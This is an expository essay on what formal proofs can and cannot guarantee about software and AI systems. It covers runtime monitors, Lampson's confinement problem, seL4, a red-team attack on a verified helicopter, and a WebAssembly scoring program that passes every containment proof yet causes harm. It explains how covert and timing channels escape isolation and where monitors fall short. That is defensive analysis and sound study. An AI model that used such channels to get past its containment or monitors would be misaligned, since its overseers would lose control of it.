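# Containment properties and consequence properties in AI safety

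## Properties of code and properties of its consequences

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, alongside ordinary testing, to show that a program obeys a written rule. Engineers have applied it to compilers and operating systems, and some AI safety researchers want to apply it to AI systems or the software around them. How much safety a proof provides depends on the rule. Rules about what a program does inside the computer are far easier to write down and verify than rules about what happens to people afterwards.

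A hospital ward might use a small program to work out doses of a medicine. The program reads a file containing only a child's weight in kilograms, multiplies the weight by 10, prints the result as a dose in milligrams, and stops. The ward would want it to be true that the program never opens a network connection and that nobody is worse off because it ran. With a program this short, an engineer could prove the claim about the network without much trouble. Nobody knows how to prove the claim about people, and it is not obvious what such a proof would start from.

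The claim about the network is a containment property, which concerns what a program can do at its own boundary (memory, files, network, time) and is stated in quantities that the machine handles. The claim about people is a consequence property, which concerns what happens to people or the world because the program ran or somebody used its output.

### Traces and safety properties

To prove anything about the dose program, the engineer first needs a specification, a formula in a fixed logic that defines what the program must or must not do. A proof is a series of steps from the text of the code to the formula, each allowed by a rule of the logic. Because the engineer reasons about the code rather than particular runs, the conclusion holds for every input. Testing the program with a thousand different weights would not show what it does with any other weight.

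The formula usually concerns traces. A trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through as it runs, or in some treatments the sequence of events. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call such a sequence an execution and define a property as a set of executions; a program has the property if every execution it can produce lies in the set. They then separate safety properties, under which some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, under which some "good thing" eventually does. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any continuation. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

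σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

If an execution violates a safety property, it does so by some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. The network claim is a safety property because an execution violates it at the first state in which a connection is open. "The program eventually stops" is a liveness property. However long the program has been running, it might stop at the next step, so no finite stretch of the trace can refute the claim. "The program stops within 10,000 steps" is a safety property because an execution violates it by reaching step 10,001. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property, in their sense of the word, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

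"Safety" in this literature is a technical term that has little to do with whether anyone gets hurt. The definition requires only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point, and Alpern and Schneider concede that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. Poisoning a child meets the requirement, since it happens at some moment and nobody can undo it. But the states of the dose program consist of a file, a number or two and a position in the code. No state includes a child, so no set of these traces corresponds to the runs after which a child falls ill.

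### What a monitor can enforce

An engineer who cannot prove in advance that a program obeys a rule might still enforce the rule by having a second program monitor the first and stop it before it breaks the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of this method for all mechanisms that observe a running program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, including firewalls and most operating system protections. Such a monitor has access to only one run, up to the present step, so it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Each run must pass or fail by itself. If a partial run fails, every continuation of it must also fail, because the program might halt at that point. And every failing run must fail after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only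 safety properties.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and switches to the second when the program first reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sends, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. Schneider points out that the formula captures the informal rule only if the engineer has found every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones, and listed them all under "send".

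Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the engineer states the limit in execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

Other security policies are not sets of traces. Whether a run leaks a secret value into a public one depends partly on what the public value would have been in runs with other secrets, so inspecting a single run cannot settle it. Noninterference is the property that changing secret inputs changes nothing an outside observer can see. Proving it requires reasoning about all of a program's runs together, as researchers have done for the operating-system kernel seL4. Theorem provers can supply such proofs because they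 work from the code. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that excludes leaks, which means it also halts harmless runs. Schneider notes the limiting case, a rule that permits no runs.

The ward's claim about people resembles information flow in this respect. "Worse off because it ran" compares what happened with what would have happened if the program had not run, and a monitor can observe only what happened. It would therefore have no violation to detect even if somebody found a way to represent the child in the program's states.

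### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have treated containment as a problem in its own right since Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. By then, designers knew how to stop the service from reading or altering anything the customer had not given it access to. Lampson observed that the service could still harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the customer's input to the service's owner. He put performance aside and defined the confinement problem as preventing leaks.

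Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones, in which the service writes the data to a file in its owner's directory or sends the owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It can open and close a file in a pattern that one of the owner's programs reads as ones and zeros by testing whether the file is in use. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can recover the message from the slowdown in everything else. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels. They belong with what engineers now call side channels, which are paths for information, such as timing or power use, that the formal model of the machine leaves out.

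Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block all of them. Lampson called this total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, since it forbids even ordinary requests to the operating system. His alternative lets a confined program call a trusted operating system, requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too, and gives the customer control over what goes into the bill and the covert channels. If that takes too many resources, the designers can instead limit how many bits get through. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

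The bill is a permitted channel, an output that the containment rules allow because the system would be useless without it. No refinement of the rules removes such a channel. In the dose program, the permitted channel is the printed number. A ward could run that program in a locked room on a computer with no network card, and the number would still reach the nurse, because the ward bought the program to get that number.

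Lampson set aside harm through that channel. He saw no general technical remedy for a service that performs badly, "short of program certification", and he took some comfort that the customer keeps the incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim. That answer is reasonable for a payroll program. It assumes that the customer can tell when an output is wrong and that money can repair the injury, and neither is true for a child who has received twice the proper dose.

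### From the specification to the requirement

What certification would have to establish became clearer in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what customers want. Zave and her colleague Michael Jackson set out a framework for it in a paper of 1997, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Its core is a formula that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

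K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true of the world. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". S is the specification, which concerns only the events and states that the machine shares with its environment. K is domain knowledge, meaning whatever is true of the environment regardless of what the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone.

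In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) works through the example of a lift, writing E (for environment) in place of K. Suppose a passenger presses the button at a floor above the car.

- R: the car rises and comes to rest level with that floor, give or take a quarter of an inch.
- S: when the button signal arrives, set the motor to "up" and switch it on; when the sensor at the requested floor turns on, switch the motor off.
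- K: with the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The car can move only along the shaft. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels 8 more inches and halts.

The program switches the motor on, so the car rises. Because the car can only move up the shaft, it reaches the point 8.25 inches below the floor, where the sensor turns on and the program switches the motor off. The car travels another 8 inches and stops 0.25 inches below the floor, so R holds.

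An engineer can prove S of the code because every term in S denotes a signal on a wire or a bit in memory. Jackson insists that a proper specification must be achievable without appeal to facts about the surroundings. K, however, has to be learned by measuring lifts. The measurements show that a car travels 8 inches after the motor cuts out, and that figure holds until the brake wears. If the car starts to travel 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, and somebody will trip on the way out. The code will still satisfy S and the proof will still be valid, but R will have failed because K is no longer true.

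K also has to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is in use. Jackson warns that a new system can change its surroundings, including human habits, in ways that are very hard to predict. For the dose program, S is "print ten times the number in the file". K includes the assumptions that the number is the child's weight in kilograms, that 10 milligrams per kilogram is a harmless dose for any child on the ward, and that the nurse gives the dose that appears on the screen. If a nurse weighs a 20-kilogram child in pounds, she will type 44, and the screen will show 440 milligrams instead of 200. Nurses who used to work out doses by hand would have caught this, but after a year with the program they may have stopped doing the calculation.

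According to Jackson, S is much more tractable than K because hardware engineers built the computer to match its manual, so a programmer can treat it as a formal object for practical purposes. Keyboard makers, for example, designed the circuit to leave no doubt about whether a finger hit a key, whereas witnesses may disagree about whether one car hit another. On this account, the line between containment and consequence depends partly on engineering. Where people have built the surroundings to behave predictably, as in a lift shaft, K is short and mostly reliable, and an engineer can get quite far towards a proof about consequences. This is harder when the surroundings include children, whose behaviour nobody designed to be predictable.

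### Correctness relative to a model

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the alarm.

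Smith argued that programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the world, which keeps some details and omits others. A model of drug absorption, for example, includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. A proof of correctness establishes that the program and the specification agree with each other, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Whether the model fits the world is a separate question, and he held that no theory of that relation existed. The branch of logic called model theory, despite its name, covers only the relation between descriptions and models. Simulation does not help either, since people build simulators from a model. But the program acts in the world, with all the details that the model omitted. The designers at Thule did not include the moon in their model, so they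 would have left it out of their specification too.

Specifications can also miss what their writers meant even when the physical world is not involved. Smith imagines a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct and tries it on 14, and it returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds to the specification that neither answer may be 1, proves the new version correct, and gets −1 and −14.

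When Smith wrote in 1985, proofs extended only to programs of several hundred lines. Researchers have since verified much larger ones, including seL4, but his point about models does not depend on program size. If anything, it applies more widely than he took it, because containment properties are also statements about a model. "Never opens a network connection" describes a model of a processor and its devices, and covert channels use whatever that model leaves out. The difference is that the engineers who made the processor were trying to make it match the model. Smith also allows that proofs are useful, since trying to construct one forces people to spell out the model and often reveals mistakes.

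People who apply formal methods to AI security distinguish two gaps. The spec-implementation gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what the running code does. Suppose the dose program stored its result in eight bits, which can hold nothing above 255. For a child of 26 kilograms, the screen would show 4 milligrams instead of 260. An attempt to prove S would fail because of this bug, and a completed proof rules out all such bugs, provided the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes. The world-spec gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted to be true of the world. The nurse's pounds, the moon, and the factors 1 and 14 are all examples of this gap. No proof about the code can close it, because the code already does what the specification requires.

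### Three senses of "unformalizable"

People often say that nobody can formalize a consequence property such as "this does no harm". They may mean any of three things, each of which needs a very different remedy.

They may mean that a term, such as "worse off", has no agreed definition. If the program gives every child the right dose and the hospital then dismisses the pharmacist who used to check the doses, people could disagree about whether running the program left somebody worse off. Smith describes a chain of intentions behind a missile-warning system. The people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and so on down through the weapons designers and the computer companies to a technician who has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If "correct" means "as intended", somebody has to choose whose intention counts. Sometimes it is enough to stipulate a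 definition carefully. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and an airline can simply decide. But the definition of harm affects the interests of several parties, and a definition that suits one of them will not bind the others.

A property can also be well defined even when nobody has an adequate model of the relevant part of the world, or any way to measure it. "Sound the alarm only if missiles are in flight" is clear, but the designers at Thule lacked a model of everything else that reflects radar. Jackson describes a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An engineer can write that down in a line of logic, but no program can ensure it in an ordinary lift, because it has no sensor that can tell one passenger from another. The remedy is to change the lift, which Jackson calls environment engineering.

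Researchers who hope to prove consequence properties of AI systems would replace K with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody must then show that the world model matches a partly unknown reality. This is the same argument Smith makes. Its strength depends on the domain, since people can check a model of a lift shaft with a tape measure.

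Finally, a property may have both a definition and an adequate model, and the proof may still be too difficult to carry out. The usual example is a neural network. Its weights are numbers in a file and its arithmetic is fully specified, so a claim about its outputs for all possible inputs can be exact. But according to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a network of a few billion weights, small by present standards, is already far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the work, but the speaker rejects this because the results would no longer apply to the machine that runs the network. This kind of limit rises as tools improve, and it has risen since Smith put it at several hundred lines. Better tools would do little for the dose program, which is a few lines long and already easy to prove things about.

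## seL4: an operating-system kernel with proofs of isolation

On most computers, the operating-system kernel keeps each program inside its own memory. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so one bug in it can defeat every restriction on every other program. A microkernel reduces this risk by keeping only the mechanisms that need this privilege, such as managing memory and passing messages, and leaving the rest, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs.

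seL4 is a microkernel that researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, designed so that they could prove things about it. The seL4 project's history dates the first complete proof to 29 July 2009, when the team eliminated the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved theorem in their proof scripts. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a later account by the kernel's developers, no other publicly available software has undergone as much formal verification, and companies use seL4 in aerospace and in networked devices.

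### From the specification to the binary

The 2009 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what a specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues built it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people supply the ideas and the software checks every step (*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, 2009). The proof links three descriptions of the kernel.

- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, defines what each operation does. Its scheduler, for example, picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. (A thread is a single sequence of instructions in progress.)
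- The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, defines how the kernel does it. Here the scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest.
- The C code, 8,700 lines long, does the same with pointers and packed bits, fast enough for real use.

The relation between neighbouring levels is called refinement. Write execution(M, s, a) for the set of observable states that a machine M can reach from state s by a sequence of transitions a. Then C refines A if, for every s and a,

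execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a).

The lower level may settle choices that the upper level leaves open, but it can never do anything the upper level rules out. Because sequences of steps can have any length, the team proved this one step at a time. They defined a relation R between concrete and abstract states. For example, R might pair a linked list in memory with the tree it represents. They then showed that whenever two states are related by R and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step such that the new states are also related by R. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

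Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The finished proof implies that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call (a program's request to the kernel). The proof also covers hostile programs, because its model allows programs outside the kernel to change any memory they can access, in any way, at any step.

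The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years.

Student projects and an early port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, though the comparison overstates the advantage of proof over testing a little, since nobody had run a dedicated testing campaign. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten code updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but a line of code checked for zero instead.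 The step from the abstract to the executable specification exposed deeper errors. It led to some 500 changes across the two specifications, about half of which corrected faults in the algorithms or the design.

Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. When the team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, the new code was less than 5% of the total, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

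In 2009 the team still had to trust the compiler that turned the C into machine code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report a further proof that the compiled binary matches the meaning of the C. This removes the compiler and linker from the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. Automatic solvers did part of this proof outside Isabelle/HOL, so the chain from specification to binary is not strictly a single theorem in one system. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

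### Integrity and confidentiality

The proofs described so far show that seL4 matches its specification, but not that a kernel with that specification keeps programs apart. Isolation in seL4 depends on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to an object, such as a page of memory, with a set of rights over it. Whoever sets up a system distributes capabilities to its components, and this distribution amounts to a policy about which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others.

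In 2011, Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about such policies. The first established authority confinement, which means that no component ever acquires rights beyond those in the policy, and the second established integrity, which means that no component can change data without the policy's permission. Neither property prevents a component from learning something it shouldn't. In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference, which forbids such leaks.

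Suppose a clinic's computer has two partitions, which are groups of programs and memory that the kernel keeps apart. One holds a patient's test result, the other displays the weather, and the policy allows no information to pass from the first to the second. Now compare two runs that differ at the start only in the test result, which is positive in one and negative in the other. If the kernel enforces noninterference, the weather partition's memory and registers are the same in both runs after any number of steps. If the kernel instead left the test result in a register when it switched partitions, that register would differ between the runs, and the weather program could read the result from it.

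Murray and colleagues' definition generalises this comparison. Let s and t be two states that the system can reach, and p a partition. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions, including p itself, that the policy permits to influence p during the next n steps from s, directly or through others. The property requires that, for every n, s, t and p:

if s and t agree on the scheduler and on every partition in sources(n, s, p), then any two states reached by n steps from s and from t agree on p.

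In the example, the policy does not include the clinical partition among the weather partition's sources, so the weather partition must end up the same even if s and t differ in the test result.

Murray and colleagues reduced this to a condition on single steps. If the running partition has no permission to influence p, the integrity theorem already implies that p does not change. If it does have permission, they had to show that the kernel reveals to p only information the policy allows p to receive. Most of their effort went into this second case.

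Murray and colleagues proved the property for the abstract specification and used refinement to extend it to the C code, which they estimate reduced the effort by a factor of ten. Noninterference compares runs, so an implementation can violate it while doing only what a leak-free specification allows. For example, a specification that allows either thread A or thread B to run reveals no secrets. An implementation that runs A when a secret bit is 1 and B when it is 0 refines that specification but leaks the bit. They therefore required that no open choice in the specification be visible to programs, and spent about 23 person-months making the specification more deterministic. The security proofs took another 26 person-months.

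The team found no leak that required repairing the kernel's code, although it had to add a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed share of time. It also found channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Deleting the last capability to an object also deletes the object, so a partition could delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still held one. The remedy is to create a spare copy of every shared capability at start-up and store it where no partition can reach it.

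### The trusted base

The theorems hold only if certain other things are true, and the seL4 papers list them in unusual detail.

- The hardware behaves as the formal model describes. If somebody ported seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still go through while secrets leaked.
- A few hundred lines of assembly code do what the specification requires of them, including the instructions that manage the processor's caches.
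- The boot code leaves the kernel in a state that satisfies the invariants, and whoever configures the system sets up the partitions according to the policy.
- Devices do not write to memory directly. Many devices can, for speed, and a device that does so bypasses the processor's checks. The noninterference proof assumes that this facility, called direct memory access, is off.
- Programs learn only from the registers and memory in the model, so the theorem does not cover what they might infer from precise timing.

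Isabelle/HOL is also part of the trusted base, but only a small part, because its compact core must check every derivation and independent programs can recheck the result.

Timing is the most serious omission. The model represents time only as a count of timer ticks, but partitions on a real processor share hardware that affects their speed. One partition's activity changes what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and this changes how long the next partition's reads take. The theorem compares only the weather partition's contents, which would match in the two runs even though its running time differed. A partition can also delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends, because the kernel mostly ignores interrupts while it handles a call. The next partition might infer something from the delay.

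These are side channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973, and Murray and colleagues gave a similar answer. They argued that nobody can remove such channels completely on ordinary modern hardware, so designers should limit how much information gets through, which reduces performance by an amount that depends on the deployment. Later research on "time protection" is more ambitious. The kernel divides the shared hardware between partitions or resets it at each switch, and pads the switch to a constant length. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gives a machine-checked proof that these measures work in a generic model of an operating system. The proof does not cover seL4's C code, and it requires hardware that lets the kernel reset the relevant state.

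Assumptions like these have failed in other verified software. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which programs on several machines cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers to clients. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. They found none in the proved protocols. The study did not include seL4, but seL4's proof similarly depends on unverified assembly and boot code.

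A test of C compilers showed the same pattern. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who fed randomly generated programs to many compilers, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested that they could not make produce wrong code, after about six CPU-years of trying. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, including the code that the proof assumes is correct.

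### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the largest practical trial of seL4's isolation as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of the test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A flight computer controls the aircraft, and a mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages payloads such as a camera.

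DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers to attack the helicopter before and after the new software was installed. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team compromised the original system within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults in third-party components. The attackers could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

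Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first moved its existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This step alone did not make anything safer. Next they split the software into partitions with limited connections between them. They rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out most memory errors, and left the camera software running on Linux in its own partition. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the Red Team installed its code in this non-critical partition.

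The attackers received all the source code and documentation, could observe all external communication, and had root access (full control) inside the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, under two attacks. A modified USB device injected a virus that tried to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. Meanwhile, rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated restricted airspace. Neither attack affected the flight, and the safety pilot did not touch the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board and presents the flight as a sign of its confidence in the software.

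The Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of the aircraft. Its final report recorded no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components, and described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". The team also took complete control of the original version of a small quadcopter, but the same attacks failed against the verified version.

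These results support the claim that isolation works in a real machine against skilled people who know its design. They don't show how much seL4 contributed, because the engineers also changed the architecture, the programming language and the handling of commands. No one proved the whole helicopter secure, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the argument from the kernel's theorems to the aircraft's security as informal. The flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system and was protected because it could reach the outside world only through the mission computer.

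### Verified isolation in 2025 and 2026

seL4 has remained in use and under development. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team had completed an initial integration of the kernel into software that runs missions for autonomous aircraft. Anyone deploying seL4 has to check which proofs apply to their processor and configuration. The 2009 proof covered a single processor core, for instance, and when *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared, only one processor architecture, ARMv7, had the full set of proofs.

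Cloud companies have a commercial reason to want this kind of assurance, since they use software called a hypervisor to run different customers' virtual machines on the same hardware. In 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine for its Graviton5 machines. This small component, written in Rust, sits beneath the main hypervisor and controls which memory each virtual machine can reach, so customers don't have to trust the much larger hypervisor to keep their virtual machines separate.

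The announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL. They prove that the engine behaves as specified for all its operations and preserves the integrity and confidentiality of customers' machines, provided the modelling assumptions are accurate. The confidentiality theorem is another noninterference result, but it holds "up-to permitted flows", meaning that it excludes information the rules allow a virtual machine to release. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* calls the engine the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. AWS says testing remains essential, partly because it covers areas that the proofs do not yet cover.

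Many of the remaining weaknesses are in the shared layers that everyone's proofs rest on. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, a draft of July 2026, Peter Sewell of Cambridge and Pichon-Pharabod list seL4, Nitro and Android's pKVM hypervisor among the successes of rigorous specification, but note that each took a substantial group many years. They say engineers still lack well-tested formal descriptions of what a proof has to assume, such as the behaviour of processors, compilers and the C language itself. No single company controls these layers or profits enough from improving them, so Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod ask governments, companies and charities for hundreds of millions of dollars for a joint effort.

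One of Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's proposals concerns the trusted base. They want specifications that a computer can run to check whether a recorded behaviour of a real processor is allowed. Engineers could then test a hardware model against the hardware instead of assuming that they match. Such testing can't cover every case, but it would catch some of the mismatches that a proof leaves undetected. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect the need to grow as AI systems write more code. They note that a small, conventional proof checker can verify a proof whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

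### Inside the partition

The seL4 proofs hold for any program in a partition because the model places no restriction on what the program does with its own memory. For the same reason, they don't show whether a particular program is any good. A hospital could run the dose program from the previous section in its own partition, with permission only to send a number to the screen. If a programmer had typed 100 in place of 10, the kernel would let the program display a tenfold overdose, and every theorem about seL4 would still hold.

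Under the definition of noninterference, the dose program becomes one of the screen's sources once the policy allows it to influence the screen. The definition then compares only runs in which the dose program starts in the same state, so it places no condition on how the screen may differ when that state differs. The theorem therefore restricts which programs may influence the number on the screen, but not what number they send.

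The helicopter's designers faced the same limit. An attacker in control of the camera partition could still send false data to the mission software, because the mission software needed the camera's data. seL4 could not detect false data, so the engineers wrote separate checks. For commands from the ground, Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator of a military vehicle may do. They acknowledged that they had no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over such a user's identity.

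## A sandboxed scoring program with four proofs and a harmful score

Neural networks are hard to verify, so some researchers hope to extract what a network has learned into an ordinary program that people can read and prove things about. Hospitals already use learned scores to decide which patients should get extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse, and a simple score of this kind would fit into a few lines of code. Suppose a program takes the number of a patient's chronic conditions, c, and the cost of the patient's care last year in thousands of dollars, s, and returns

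score = 10c + s.

The hospital has a fixed number of places and offers them to the patients with the highest scores.

The hospital could run this program in a WebAssembly sandbox. WebAssembly is an instruction format that browsers and servers use to run code they don't trust. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has its own block of memory, and the software that loads it, called the host, controls everything else. Here the host copies a patient's record into the memory, passes the program the record's address, and reads the number that comes back. The program has seven instructions:

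```
local.get 0          ;; the record's address
i32.load             ;; read c
i32.const 10
i32.mul              ;; 10c
local.get 0
i32.load offset=4    ;; read s
i32.add              ;; 10c + s
```

### Four formulas

The hospital wants the program to stay inside its memory, open no network connection, stop promptly and leave enough memory for everything else on the machine. These are all containment properties that an engineer can write as formulas. WebAssembly measures memory in pages of 65,536 bytes. Let pᵢ be the number of pages the program has at step i. If step i accesses memory, let aᵢ be the first address it uses and wᵢ the number of bytes it reads or writes. Let m be the module, n the number of steps in a run, and F and P limits that the hospital chooses.

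- Bounds: for every step i that accesses memory, 0 ≤ aᵢ and aᵢ + wᵢ ≤ 65,536 × pᵢ.
- Network: imports(m) = ∅.
- Fuel: n ≤ F.
- Pages: for every i, pᵢ ≤ P.

The runtime, the part of the host that executes the module, enforces the bounds at every access. If an access would run past the end of the memory, the runtime "traps", halting the program with an error before the access happens. The program's two loads read the eight bytes starting at the record's address r, so an engineer can prove in advance that neither load will trap if r + 8 ≤ 65,536.

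The network formula is a check on the module's file. WebAssembly has no instruction that opens a connection, reads a file or gets the time. A module can do these things only by calling functions that the host supplies, and it has to list those functions as imports. The scoring program lists none. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the engineer has found every way to send one, and WebAssembly's design makes those ways much easier to find.

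Some WebAssembly runtimes, such as Wasmtime, offer fuel, although it is not part of the standard. The runtime starts with a fuel budget, deducts from it as instructions execute, and traps when it runs out. The scoring program has no loops, so any budget that covers seven instructions is enough. A program with loops might run out of fuel, and the hospital would then get no score. The runtime also enforces the page limit by refusing any request for memory beyond P pages, which the scoring program never makes.

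### The proofs behind the sandbox

These checks are reliable only if no module can reach a state for which the language has no rule, because its behavior from there would be undefined. The type soundness theorem rules out such states. Conrad Watt proved it for WebAssembly in Isabelle in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), and his work on the proof exposed several problems in the official specification. *CT-Wasm* (2018), which adds types for secret data, reuses about 8,600 lines of Isabelle from his model.

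Type soundness usually consists of two properties, progress and preservation. *RichWasm* (Paraskevopoulou, Fitzgibbons and colleagues, 2024) proves both for a richer version of the language. Progress means that a well-typed program has finished, has trapped, or can take another step. Preservation means that the program is still well typed after any step. Together they imply that a run never reaches a state the rules don't cover. Under those rules, a load returns the bytes if they lie within the memory and traps if they don't, so no run of a valid module can read past the end of the memory.

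This is a theorem about the language, but a compiler still has to turn the module into machine code. In March 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed that their compiler miscalculated some addresses, letting a module read and write far outside its own memory. This was a spec-implementation gap, which a proof about the compiler can close. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents two compilers. One has a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox. The other translates modules into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler for the guarantee.

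The bounds formula covers only the edge of the whole memory, so if the host left the previous patient's record in that memory, the program could read it without violating the formula. MSWASM, a variant of the language, tracks the bounds of individual objects, and *AEGIS* (2025) extends type safety to cover this kind of error.

### Two programs that differ in one byte

If all these proofs are complete and the compiler is correct, the runtime enforces the formulas for bounds, fuel and pages on every valid module, whatever the module computes. The network formula depends only on the list of imports. Any scoring function that can be written as a module without imports therefore passes all four checks. A program that gives everyone zero passes, and so does one that ranks the healthiest patients first, so passing gives no reason to think a program's score is good.

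The program above is A, and B is the same program with 1 in place of 10, so it returns c + s. Their compiled files differ by one byte. Both programs read the same addresses, execute the same number of instructions and use the same memory. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients and 100 places.

| Patients | Conditions | Cost last year | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
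| 50 | 5 | $20,000 | 70 | 25 |
| 50 | 5 | $5,000 | 55 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | $25,000 | 35 | 26 |
| 850 | 1 | $2,000 | 12 | 3 |

Program A assigns the places to the 100 patients with five conditions. Program B assigns 50 of them to patients who have one condition and a large bill, perhaps for an operation from which they have recovered. The 50 patients who lose their places are as ill as those in the first row, but their care costs less, perhaps because they live two bus rides from the clinic or have jobs that make it hard to attend appointments. Some may end up in hospital because nobody called them.

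The containment proofs are still useful to a hospital that runs code from an outside supplier, because they guarantee that neither program can send patients' records to a stranger. But they allow the programs to output a score, and in B's case the score causes the harm.

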